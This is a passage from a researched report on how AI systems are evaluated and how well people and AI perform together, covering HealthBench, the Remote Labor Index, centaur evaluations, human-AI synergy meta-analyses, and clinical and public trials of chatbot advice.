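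Surge AI checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one, the winning answer included a made-up detail about *The Wizard of Oz*. The company has a commercial reason to prefer paid raters, and some of the disagreement would be a matter of taste. But visitors don't have to check facts, and their votes don't show whether they did. An Arena rating is good evidence of which answers visitors like to the prompts they choose, but much weaker evidence of which answers are correct.

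### Criteria written by doctors

For HealthBench, a medical benchmark released in 2025, OpenAI asked experts to define good answers in advance. The benchmark contains 5,000 realistic conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that 262 doctors from 60 countries helped write them, covering 26 specialties and 49 languages. Each conversation ends with a question for the model, and doctors wrote a separate checklist for each one, with 48,562 criteria in all. According to TechRound, each criterion is worth up to 10 points, or carries a penalty if it describes something harmful.

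The score is the points earned divided by the maximum available. For the woman with the leftover rice, a doctor might give 8 points for warning about rice left out overnight and 4 for asking how long it was out, and deduct 6 for claiming that reheating makes it safe. An answer that gives the warning but also makes the false claim earns 2 of 12 points, or 0.17. Most visitors to a voting site would not know that some toxins in rice survive reheating, but with this method one person who knows it can affect every model's score.

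The August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 0.32. By 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 0.60, xAI's Grok 3 scored 0.54 and Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 0.52.

OpenAI also used HealthBench to test whether doctors could write better answers than the models. Doctors working without AI scored lowest. Doctors who could edit answers from the September 2024 models improved them, so the combination beat both the doctor alone and the model alone, which is synergy. Doctors no longer improved the answers when they came from the April 2025 models, o3 and GPT-4.1.

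OpenAI acknowledges that doctors do not normally write chat-style answers. A doctor might give correct advice in two sentences and lose points for leaving out items on a long checklist, or make an edit that helps the patient but matches no criterion. The doctors also had only the text of the conversation, whereas in a clinic they could examine the patient. The finding that doctors stopped raising the scores of written answers therefore does not show that they stopped contributing to medical care.

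### Checking the AI grader against doctors

Doctors wrote the criteria, but GPT-4.1 grades each answer against them. To show that GPT-4.1 grades much as doctors would, OpenAI collected doctors' verdicts on a sample of answers. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts, from 186 doctors on 29,511 cases. Each case pairs one answer with one criterion, and usually two doctors judged it.

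The doctors said that the answer met the criterion 77% of the time. A useless grader that always said "met" would therefore agree with them 77% of the time. To avoid rewarding this, researchers calculate an F1 score for each verdict:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For "met", precision is the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that the doctor agreed with, and recall is the share of the doctor's "met" verdicts that the grader also gave. The final score averages the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met". The useless grader gets 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "not met", an average of about 0.44.

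GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 as a grader, and researchers have since tried others. *MeditronFO* (2026) describes a way to build medical language models, and *JHealthBench-L* (2026) is a Japanese version of the test.

| AI grader | Cases | AI grader against doctors | Doctors against one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B, in *MeditronFO* | Full English set | 0.698 | 0.672 |
| Several graders, in *JHealthBench-L* | Small part of the English set | 0.667 to 0.674 | 0.728 |
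| Qwen3.8-27B, in *JHealthBench-L* | Japanese set | 0.851 | Not available |

On the full English set, the AI grader matched doctors slightly better than doctors matched one another. On the small subset, the graders did somewhat worse than the doctors. The best comparison for the Japanese set is between scores for whole conversations, where 1 is full marks. Two doctors differed by 0.235 on average, and Qwen3.8-27B differed from the reference scores by 0.144.

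Matching doctors this well is a modest achievement, because they often disagree. Borgohain and Mariathas found a split verdict in 22.5% of cases. Replacing strict or lenient doctors would hardly reduce the disagreement, since differences between individual doctors explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. The criterion explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% was specific to the case. Doctors mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and disagreed about those in between. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation more than doubled the odds of a split, but genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Clearer conversations should reduce disagreement, though probably not by much, because even missing context explained only about 3% of the variation.

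Two graders can also agree with doctors about equally well and still give different marks. When *MeditronFO* graded the model gpt-oss-120b with its own grader, the model's score on one part of HealthBench was 6.4 points lower than OpenAI's published figure. On two other parts, the model scored higher with little reasoning than it had with a lot of reasoning in OpenAI's tests. No single correction could reconcile the two graders' scores, so *MeditronFO* compares only models scored by the same grader. To guard against favouritism, *JHealthBench-L* has a second grader also rank any model that comes from the same developer as the first grader. In OpenAI's original results, GPT-4.1 was both the grader and one of the highest-scoring models.

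### Judging work against a professional's

A checklist works less well for a logo or an animated film. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tried detailed checklists but found that work could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional, so they asked people for an overall judgement.

The test consists of 240 freelance projects in fields including product design, architecture, video, audio and data analysis. Most came from freelancers on Upwork, who supplied the client's brief, any input files and their own finished work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI system gets the brief and the files and produces its own version. Three evaluators then compare it with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The share of projects that pass is the *automation rate*.

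Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence of their reliability because nearly all the work failed. Two evaluators who each passed 2.9% of the work at random would agree just as often. A separate task gives better evidence. Evaluators compared two AI versions and could choose either or call them equal. They agreed 56.9% of the time, against 33% expected by chance, and made opposite choices in only 5.9% of cases. The researchers expected agreement on the main measure to fall as AI work improved and became harder to judge. Evaluators spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each decision.

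In October 2025 the best system, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or about six projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a rate of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, compared with 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

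Better models do not account for all of this rise. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the first systems could spend up to $30 on each project. In July 2026 the limit was $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for the others. The newer systems also had a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI that criticised each draft until it accepted the work or the budget ran out. These changes are reasonable for systems that do real work, but the first and last figures therefore do not compare models under the same conditions.

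Paying people to judge every project is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opened and examined both versions. The researchers adjusted its threshold for accepting work until its overall pass rate on four older systems roughly matched that of human judges. They then tried it on two newer models.

| Models | Passed by people | Passed by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older systems, combined | 3.3% | About 3% |
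| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did (a rank correlation of 0.90) but overstated the newer models' success by a factor of two to three. One project shows how this can happen. GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and supply a 3D model and a realistic picture of it. It made a good-looking picture with an image generator, but the 3D model was crude. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and look around, which AI systems still did badly. A threshold suited to clumsy work was therefore wrong for work that looked better than it was. The Center for AI Safety concluded that the AI judge could track relative progress, but that people were still needed to measure how much work would be acceptable.

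The automation rate measures how often a system can deliver acceptable work without help. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require teamwork or talking to the client, so the rate doesn't measure what happens when a client sends a draft back with comments. Fable 5's design for an engagement ring looked good at first, but its prongs were crude. One comment from a jeweller might have been enough to get them fixed, but the ring counts as a failure, the same as an empty file.

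Success on these projects may not carry over to other jobs, either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the organisation's standard for employees.

### Scoring the person and the model together

Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, propose *centaur evaluations*, in which a person and a model solve a task together and receive a joint score. Freestyle chess was an early example. They argue that testing models alone encourages developers to build models that replace people, and that joint tests would reward models for helping people. Joint tests could also measure helpfulness directly, without relying on a judge's opinion of whether an answer looks helpful.

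As the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* explains, an evaluation has to specify who takes part and with what training, what the person and the model can each see and do, and how to score the result. The score of model i with a person is

Y = fi(K, L)

K is the computing budget, such as the number of tokens the model may process, and L is the human time in minutes. Setting K to zero gives the person's score without AI, and setting L to zero gives the model's score without a person. Telling augmentation from synergy requires both baselines.

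Suppose two models have the same computing budget, and a person working alone for 20 minutes scores 55. The scores below are invented.

| | No human time | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 73 | 74 |
| Model B | 62 | 76 | 80 |

An ordinary benchmark would rank A first, but B is the better choice for anyone who plans to spend ten minutes on the task. The table also shows that, with B, the first ten minutes of human time add 1.4 points per minute and the next ten add only 0.4. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab suggests reporting such marginal values for both people's time and computing. If doubling B's computing budget would raise its score without a person from 62 to 66, the extra computing would add 4 points, compared with 14 from ten minutes of human time. At $60 an hour, those ten minutes cost $10, which a company can compare with the price of the extra tokens.

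In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) want such tests to measure the quality of the result and also whether the person learned something, felt in control and relied on the AI appropriately, and how well the two recovered from misunderstandings. A joint score alone could reward a model that does everything while the person watches. They cite research by Bansal and colleagues showing that the most accurate model can make a worse partner, because people find it hard to predict when it will be wrong.

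They want to keep tests of models working alone, which they see as measuring something different. A self-driving car, for example, has to be safe by itself, so it must be tested alone. They also point out that one kind of joint test is already common. When researchers test whether a model could help someone build a weapon, they measure what a person and a model can do together.

Both papers assume that benchmarks influence what developers build. This is plausible, since Meta seems to have tuned a model for a leaderboard. It is less clear that changing the benchmarks would make developers favour helping people over replacing them. If a company can sell a system that does a whole job, it has a reason to build one whatever the leaderboards measure.

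### Cost, reproducibility and differences between participants

Testing people and a model together requires participants, payment and often approval from an ethics board, whereas testing a model on a fixed set of questions takes little more than computing time. Researchers may also have to repeat the joint test for each new model. Kulveit and colleagues reply that few models need a full joint test. They propose testing each model alone, then with simulated people, and recruiting real participants only when it is close to release. Researchers could share test environments and recruit people through services like those that find patients for clinical trials. Haupt and Brynjolfsson's project would also use crowdworkers, competitions, and A/B tests in real products.

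Testing with simulated people is cheap, but they may not behave like real ones. In chess, Maia could stand in for a strong amateur because it had learned from a huge number of human games. Few other activities have such a complete record. Kulveit and colleagues accept that language models imitating people probably show too little bias, fatigue, emotion and variety, and would use them only for early screening. If A/B tests measure what users like, they have the same weakness that OpenAI discovered with GPT-4o.

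Reproducibility is a harder problem, because people differ so much. A common rule for planning an experiment is that each group needs about

16 × (standard deviation / difference)²

participants. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting a 5-point difference between two models takes about 256 people per model. Ten models would take 2,560 people, and the next study, with different people, could still rank close competitors differently. Having each person use both models on different tasks would reduce the numbers, because a skilled participant would then raise both scores.

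Kulveit and colleagues reply that psychology and other fields have long used methods for dealing with such variation. They consider skill at working with AI the most important difference to measure, and would measure it first. That seems right, particularly for competitions in which entrants bring their own human partner. For example, a test that attributed the 2005 freestyle chess result to the winners' engines would have missed the winners' preparation.

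Even a precise average can hide differences between groups. Kulveit and colleagues describe Chen and Chan's study of creative work, in which non-experts produced work closer to experts' when a model commented on their drafts. When the model wrote the first draft, experts did worse, apparently because they stuck too closely to it. A single score for that model would depend on how many experts took part and whether the test had the model comment on drafts or write them. The formula fi(K, L) does not account for this, since it includes minutes of human time without distinguishing whose they are.

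Trust and mental effort are also hard to measure at scale. Human-computer interaction researchers have tested questionnaires and observation methods for this, but these are difficult to use for a leaderboard with hundreds of remote entries. Click records are easy to collect, but someone first has to show that they measure trust.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest a first test that uses real software problems from public code repositories. Some would go to people alone, some to AI alone, some to a person and an AI working at the same time, and some to a pair taking turns. The researchers would count problems solved, measure time spent, and record whether people were right when they overruled the AI. Participants would also solve separate problems without AI before and after the test, to check whether working with AI had made them better or worse programmers. By 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy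 Lab was still preparing its own centaur evaluations.

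## Whether people and AI together outperform either alone

Freestyle chess and centaur evaluations give a person and a machine one joint score. Researchers have also run hundreds of smaller experiments in which people classify images, detect fake reviews or diagnose patients with an AI's advice. Most of these experiments compare people's performance with and without the AI but do not score the AI alone, so they can test whether the AI helps people do better (augmentation) but not whether the two together outperform either alone (synergy).

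### Putting different experiments on one scale

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that included a score for the AI alone.

One experiment may count correct answers, another the minutes taken, and a third quality on a seven-point scale. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore converted each result to *Hedges' g*, a difference between two averages measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples:

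g = J × (average score together − baseline) / standard deviation

The baseline is the average score of people alone when measuring augmentation, and the better of that score and the AI's when measuring synergy. The standard deviation measures how much scores vary between participants. The factor J corrects for small experiments' tendency to overestimate differences. It is roughly 1 − 3/(4N − 9), where N is the total number of participants, so with 50 participants it is 0.98.

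Suppose people average 65% alone and 75% with an AI, the AI averages 80% alone, and the standard deviation is 10 points. With 50 participants, g is 0.98 for augmentation, a large gain over people alone, and −0.49 for synergy, a medium loss compared with the AI alone. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

Two experiments with the same g can have quite different gains in points, because g is roughly the gain divided by the standard deviation. A gain of 5 points gives a g of about 0.5 if the standard deviation is 10, but only about 0.25 if it is 20.

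### The 2024 meta-analysis

The experiments came from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023, and most of the AI systems in them were not generative. Many experiments tested several versions of a task or measured several outcomes, so together the experiments produced 370 values of g, called *effects*. The statistical model grouped effects from the same experiment because they are not independent.

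Augmentation, the gain over people working alone, averaged 0.64 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people working alone. But synergy, the gain over whichever of the person or the AI did better alone, was negative, averaging −0.23 standard deviations.

| Experiments | Effects | Synergy (g) | 95% interval |
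|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decisions, such as classifying an image | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation, such as writing a text | 34 | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| People better alone | 121 | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.65 |

The average conceals a lot of variation. Of the 315 effects for decisions that researchers scored by accuracy, 140 were positive.

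The result for creation could be due to chance, since its interval includes zero, but the difference between creation and decisions was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work divides more naturally between a person and an AI. For example, a person can supply the idea for a picture and leave the routine detail to the AI. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and then the person chose between the two decisions.

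Whether people or the AI performed better alone mattered more. When the AI was better, its advice improved people's performance a lot (augmentation was 0.74), but copying the AI would have improved it more. When people were better, the combination outperformed both. Averaging can't explain this, because the average of two scores is never higher than the better one. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, and Vaccaro and colleagues think people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to follow the AI.

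Showing people an explanation of the AI's answer, or its confidence, made no significant difference on average, though many researchers had studied both.

Smaller experiments tended to report larger augmentation, but not larger synergy. This can happen when journals prefer positive results, so the augmentation estimate of 0.64 may be too high. An average score also treats every error alike. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that in radiology or bail decisions, it may be worth involving a person who slightly lowers average accuracy but prevents some rare and very serious mistakes.

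### The same AI on two tasks

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the effect of people's skill with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*. In one task, crowdworkers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. In another, they identified birds in photographs, choosing from ten species. Each person judged 30 items. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer, and others saw both that answer and warnings about the kinds of item where the AI was weak, for example that it was only 20% accurate on them.

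The "AI" was a mock-up. The researchers set its answers so that 22 out of 30 were right, and put most of its errors into chosen groups, such as two similar woodpeckers or reviews with more than three exclamation marks. They told participants it was 90% accurate.

How well could a person and this AI have done together? If someone always picked the right answer whenever either of them had it, they would fail only when both were wrong. If their errors are also independent, then

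ceiling = 1 − (AI's error rate × people's error rate)

This is 1 − 0.27 × 0.45, or about 88%, for hotel reviews and 1 − 0.27 × 0.19, or about 95%, for birds. The last three rows of this table rest on the same assumptions, plus the assumption that people kept every answer on which they and the AI were both right.

| | Hotel reviews | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| People alone | 55% | 81% |
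| People with the AI | 69% | 90% |
| Ceiling | 88% | 95% |
| Cases where only one of them was right | 48% | 36% |
| Of these, people with the AI answered correctly | 60% | 86% |
| Of these, the better partner was right | 69% | 61% |

On hotel reviews, participants would have done better by always following the AI. Someone who scores 55% on questions with two possible answers does barely better than chance, so they have little basis for telling when the AI is wrong. On birds, participants chose well enough between their own answers and the AI's to outperform both people alone and the AI alone.

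The figures for people with the AI appear to come from the group that saw warnings. On hotel reviews, the warnings could have made up for participants' lack of skill at spotting fakes. If an AI is right only 20% of the time about whether a review is genuine or fake, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. A participant who followed the AI on ordinary reviews and reversed its answer on those with a warning would have got 26 out of 30 right (87%) without reading any of them. Cabrera and colleagues found no significant improvement on the reviews with warnings, and suspect that participants did not know whether to override the AI. The gain came mainly from participants following the AI more often on the other reviews.

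In the bird task, the warnings did help people correct the AI. Participants who saw its answers without warnings were worse at telling the two woodpeckers apart than people who worked alone, while those who also saw warnings were no worse than people who worked alone.

In practice, people's errors and the AI's are seldom independent. If the photographs that confuse the AI also confuse people, the best score the team can reach is lower, and in the extreme case it is no higher than the better partner's score alone. Synergy isn't guaranteed even when people are better than the AI. In a third task, classifying satellite images, people scored about 90% alone, and help from the same AI made no significant difference.

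### Generative AI

In October 2026, the same researchers published a review of experiments with generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). They used AI agents to find the papers, decide which qualified and extract the numbers. The agents repeat the process on a schedule to add new studies. The October results cover 420 papers and 1,955 effects, with almost no overlap with the earlier review.

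Augmentation averaged 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) and synergy averaged −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18). The pattern is much the same as in 2024, but the synergy average comes from only 171 effects in 54 experiments, because few researchers had tested the AI alone. Leaving out eight experiments with unusual results raised the synergy average to −0.20, which is still significantly below zero.

The 2024 review found clear synergy when people were stronger than the AI, but that finding does not seem to have held up. In the new data, people with AI did much better than people alone when the AI was stronger, but not when people were stronger. When people are stronger, they are also the baseline for synergy, so augmentation and synergy are the same number.

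Both augmentation and synergy were higher when people and AI handled different parts of a task. If dividing the work made no difference, chance would produce a gap in synergy at least this large about 3% of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, so some features would appear to matter by chance. They treat the result as a lead to test in future experiments.

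The 2024 review had only four effects of this kind, from three experiments, and they show why the division of work matters. In one experiment, an AI learned to classify images and to predict how accurately a person would classify each one. It classified the images on which its own predicted accuracy was higher and passed the rest to people, so people did not have to judge when to trust it. Together they scored 84%, compared with 75% for the AI alone and 67% for people alone. In another, physical therapists corrected the AI's analysis of a patient before it made an assessment. This raised its accuracy from 87% to 93%, while therapists alone scored 75%. In the third, summaries that an AI drafted and people edited scored 5.5 out of 7, below the 5.8 for summaries that people wrote themselves.

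### The limits of an automated review

The agents rejected about 13,000 of 15,495 records after reading only the title and abstract, so even a low error rate could have excluded many relevant studies. The agent that read full papers had to find those from most publishers on the open web, so it may have missed work behind paywalls.

The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they call a sanity check. They also had a model from a different company, Claude Fable 5.1, re-examine 30 papers per stage. Its decisions matched 90% of the original decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and it found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. Even with no errors found in 30 papers, as many as one in ten of all the papers could contain them. Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes.

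The review includes only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to publish, so many of the experiments probably used models far weaker than those of late 2026. A stronger model should help people more, but it also raises the score the person and model together have to beat.

### Whether participants had a chance to learn

The typical experiment in the 2024 review had one session of 30 items and no practice. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, argue that such experiments understate how good people could become at using AI. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave participants *outcome feedback*, which means telling them the correct answer after each case or, in a few instances, after a batch of cases. Without it, participants can see when the AI disagrees with them but never find out which answer was right.

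Berger and colleagues reanalysed all 370 effects, comparing studies with and without outcome feedback. They report *credible intervals*, which have a 95% probability of containing the true value if the model's assumptions hold.

| Studies | Outcome feedback | Effects | Synergy (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Yes | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| All | No | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
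| With AI explanations | Yes | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| With AI explanations | No | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

AI explanations made no difference on average in the 2024 review, but this average may have combined a benefit with a harm. An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing to people who cannot check it. If they learn the correct answer each time, they can find out which explanations tend to accompany mistakes.

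The evidence for this is thin. The positive estimate of 0.30 rests on 24 effects from four studies, and its interval includes zero. The difference between the last two rows is 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. The data are also correlational, because none of the 74 studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. Studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks, although the direction of the result stayed the same when Berger and colleagues accounted for other features one at a time. They also count 172 effects with explanations, whereas the 2024 review lists 142.

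The hotel experiment offers some support for the broader point about learning. Participants who saw warnings improved by about 0.6 percentage points with each review. A straight line with that slope and an average of 69% would rise from about 60% on the first review to 78% on the last, which is above the AI's 73%. The slope is imprecise because the group had only about 25 people, but the average over all 30 reviews understates how well participants were doing by the end.

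Outcome feedback is also hard to provide in many real jobs. Berger and colleagues note that people learn poorly when this feedback is late, noisy or missing. A doctor who sends a patient home may never hear whether the diagnosis was right.

### Doctors with GPT-4

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested 50 American doctors in late 2023, about half of them still in training. All could use their normal resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate. Half, chosen at random, could also use GPT-4 through ChatGPT. Each doctor had an hour to work through up to six cases. The cases were based on real patients but had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training.

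For each case, doctors named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Other doctors graded every part, so participants earned points for good reasoning as well as for the right diagnosis. The graders did not know who had used GPT-4.

The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points, with an interval from −4 to 8, so the experiment did not show that GPT-4 improved their scores. It also did not show that GPT-4 clearly saved them time. When the researchers gave the cases directly to GPT-4, its median score was 92%, an estimated 16 percentage points better than the doctors without GPT-4. The interval for that difference is wide, from 2 to 30, because GPT-4 answered each of the six cases only three times.

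Goh and colleagues suggest that prompt wording explains part of the gap. They had refined their own prompt over several attempts, whereas the doctors got no training, and a third of those in the GPT-4 group had used such a chatbot at most once before. The researchers also warn against concluding that GPT-4 should diagnose patients by itself, because clinicians had already examined each patient, decided which facts mattered and written them down.

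In the same group's next trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors described how they would manage patients' care, which often has no single right answer. GPT-4 did help this time, raising scores by 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2), and doctors spent about two minutes longer on each case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*.

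### Later trials with doctors

Two trials published in 2026 found augmentation in diagnosis as well. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested two ways of using a version of GPT-4 instructed to work through a case with a doctor. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, tested a stronger model, GPT-5, on difficult kidney cases. Their 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, could name three diagnoses per case. Those in the AI group answered first, then saw GPT-5's suggestions and could revise their answers.

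| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, adapted GPT-4 | 75% | 82% and 85% | 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues, GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

None of the three shows people and AI together outperforming either alone. This fits OpenAI's HealthBench results, in which doctors could improve the answers of 2024 models but not those of 2025 models.

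Doctors in the kidney trial gained 20 points with AI help, while Goh and colleagues had found almost no gain, but a better model may not be the only reason. The kidney trial's control group had no other resources, and the suggestions were ready-made, so the doctors did not need to know how to question a chatbot. Doctors with AI help still did worse than GPT-5 alone, mainly because they did not take some of its good advice. In 178 cases a doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's was right, and doctors corrected only 85 of them. In 69 cases the doctor was right at first and GPT-5 was wrong, and only one doctor's answer became wrong after the suggestion.

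Other doctors have been less cautious. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), those who were wrong took correct advice 64.3% of the time, and those who were right resisted wrong advice 64.6% of the time. One can work out when such rates produce synergy. Let p be the share of cases in which only the person is right and m the share in which only the AI is right. If answers that both got right stay right, and those that both got wrong stay wrong, then

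gain over the AI alone = 0.646 × p − 0.357 × m

gain over the person alone = 0.643 × m − 0.354 × p

At these rates of following advice, the combination outperforms both the doctor and the AI only if neither p (the share of cases where only the doctor is right) nor m (the share where only the AI is right) is more than about 1.8 times the other. If only the AI is right in 30% of cases and only the doctor in 5%, the combination is right about 18 percentage points more often than the doctor but about 7 points less often than the AI. People therefore need to get better at recognising good advice as AI improves, or the combination will fall behind the AI.

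Bentegeac and colleagues think training may help. They cite a trial by Qazi and colleagues in a lower-middle-income country, where doctors took a course on using AI and then scored 71.4% with it, compared with 42.6% for doctors without it.

All these trials used written cases. In trials with real patients, the clearest gains have been in detecting abnormalities in images. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that AI support raised breast cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women in a Swedish screening trial. In a colonoscopy trial, AI support raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. Both results show augmentation, but they cannot show synergy because neither trial had a group in which AI worked alone.

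### The public with chatbots

Members of the public did worse than the doctors at using AI. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested 1,298 people in Britain in 2024. Each person imagined being the patient in one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as having a sudden severe headache. They chose one of five courses of action, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

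The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site such as the National Health Service website. The researchers also gave each model the full scenarios directly.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Named one in conversation with a user | Chose the right action, alone |
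|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

People using the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming one. On this measure, people and AI together did worse than either alone. People using the models chose the right action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group.

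Information was lost in both directions. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out facts the model needed, and only seven of those users supplied more later. The models' advice was also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one got advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

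Even when a model suggested a relevant condition, people often left it out of their answer. Models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. People listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they chose barely better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random.

Standard tests did not predict these results. Models sometimes scored over 80% on medical exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of their users got the matching scenario right. Bean and colleagues also replaced the human participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people. Their results on a given scenario barely predicted how real people did on it, which is a problem for proposals to screen AI systems with simulated users.

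Part of the gap between the models and their users comes from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was relevant, which favours longer lists, and a model may list more conditions than a person would. The gap was smaller for the course of action, where each answer had to be a single option.

All three models date from 2024, and Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether better models would help real users or only widen the gap. A newer model might ask more questions before answering, which would address one of the main problems they found. The models working alone received a complete description written by doctors, whereas a chatbot at home receives only what the user types.

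## How people decide when to follow an AI's answer

In the kidney trial, doctors often kept a wrong diagnosis even after GPT-5 suggested the right one. Each time, the doctor had to judge whether their own diagnosis or GPT-5's was more likely to be right for that patient.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely at the start, and a person and an AI reach opposite answers independently. Then

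odds that the AI is right = (AI's odds of being right on its own) / (person's odds of being right on her own)

If an AI is 80% likely to be right on a question, its odds are 4 to 1. A person who disagrees with it and is 70% likely to be right has odds of 2.3 to 1. Dividing the AI's odds by hers gives 1.7 to 1, or a 63% chance that the AI is right, so she should switch to its answer. If she is 90% likely to be right, the AI's chance falls to 31% and she should keep her own answer. So besides the AI's average accuracy, she needs some idea of how reliable she and the AI each are on this particular question.

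### Over-reliance and under-reliance

*Reliance* is how far a person follows an AI's answer. *Over-reliance* is following wrong answers, and *under-reliance* is rejecting right ones. The simplest measure of over-reliance is how often people's final answers match the AI's when the AI is wrong. This measure can overstate over-reliance, because some people would have made the same mistake without the AI.

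Researchers can avoid this by recording each person's answer before and after the advice. By that measure, the doctors in the kidney trial under-relied on the AI far more than they over-relied on it, so a warning to trust AI less would probably have made their answers worse.

### Explanations of the AI's answer

An explanation might help people decide whether to follow an AI's answer, because a bad argument can expose a bad answer. Many early experiments found that people performed better with explanations. But the AI in those experiments was much more accurate than the people, so anything that made them agree with it more often would have raised their scores.

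Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, removed this advantage by choosing questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Crowdworkers judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. Everyone learned the correct answer after each question.

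On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the AI scored 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw explanations scored 88%. On the other two tasks, book reviews and logic questions, people with AI also outperformed both people alone and the AI alone, and explanations again added no significant improvement. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer improved people's accuracy when the AI was right but reduced it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. On book reviews, highlighting the AI's reasons raised accuracy even when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most of its mistakes were obvious.

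The researchers also tried showing people the case for the other answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Even if such an explanation makes someone suspect that the AI is wrong, they still have to find the right answer.

### Making people think first

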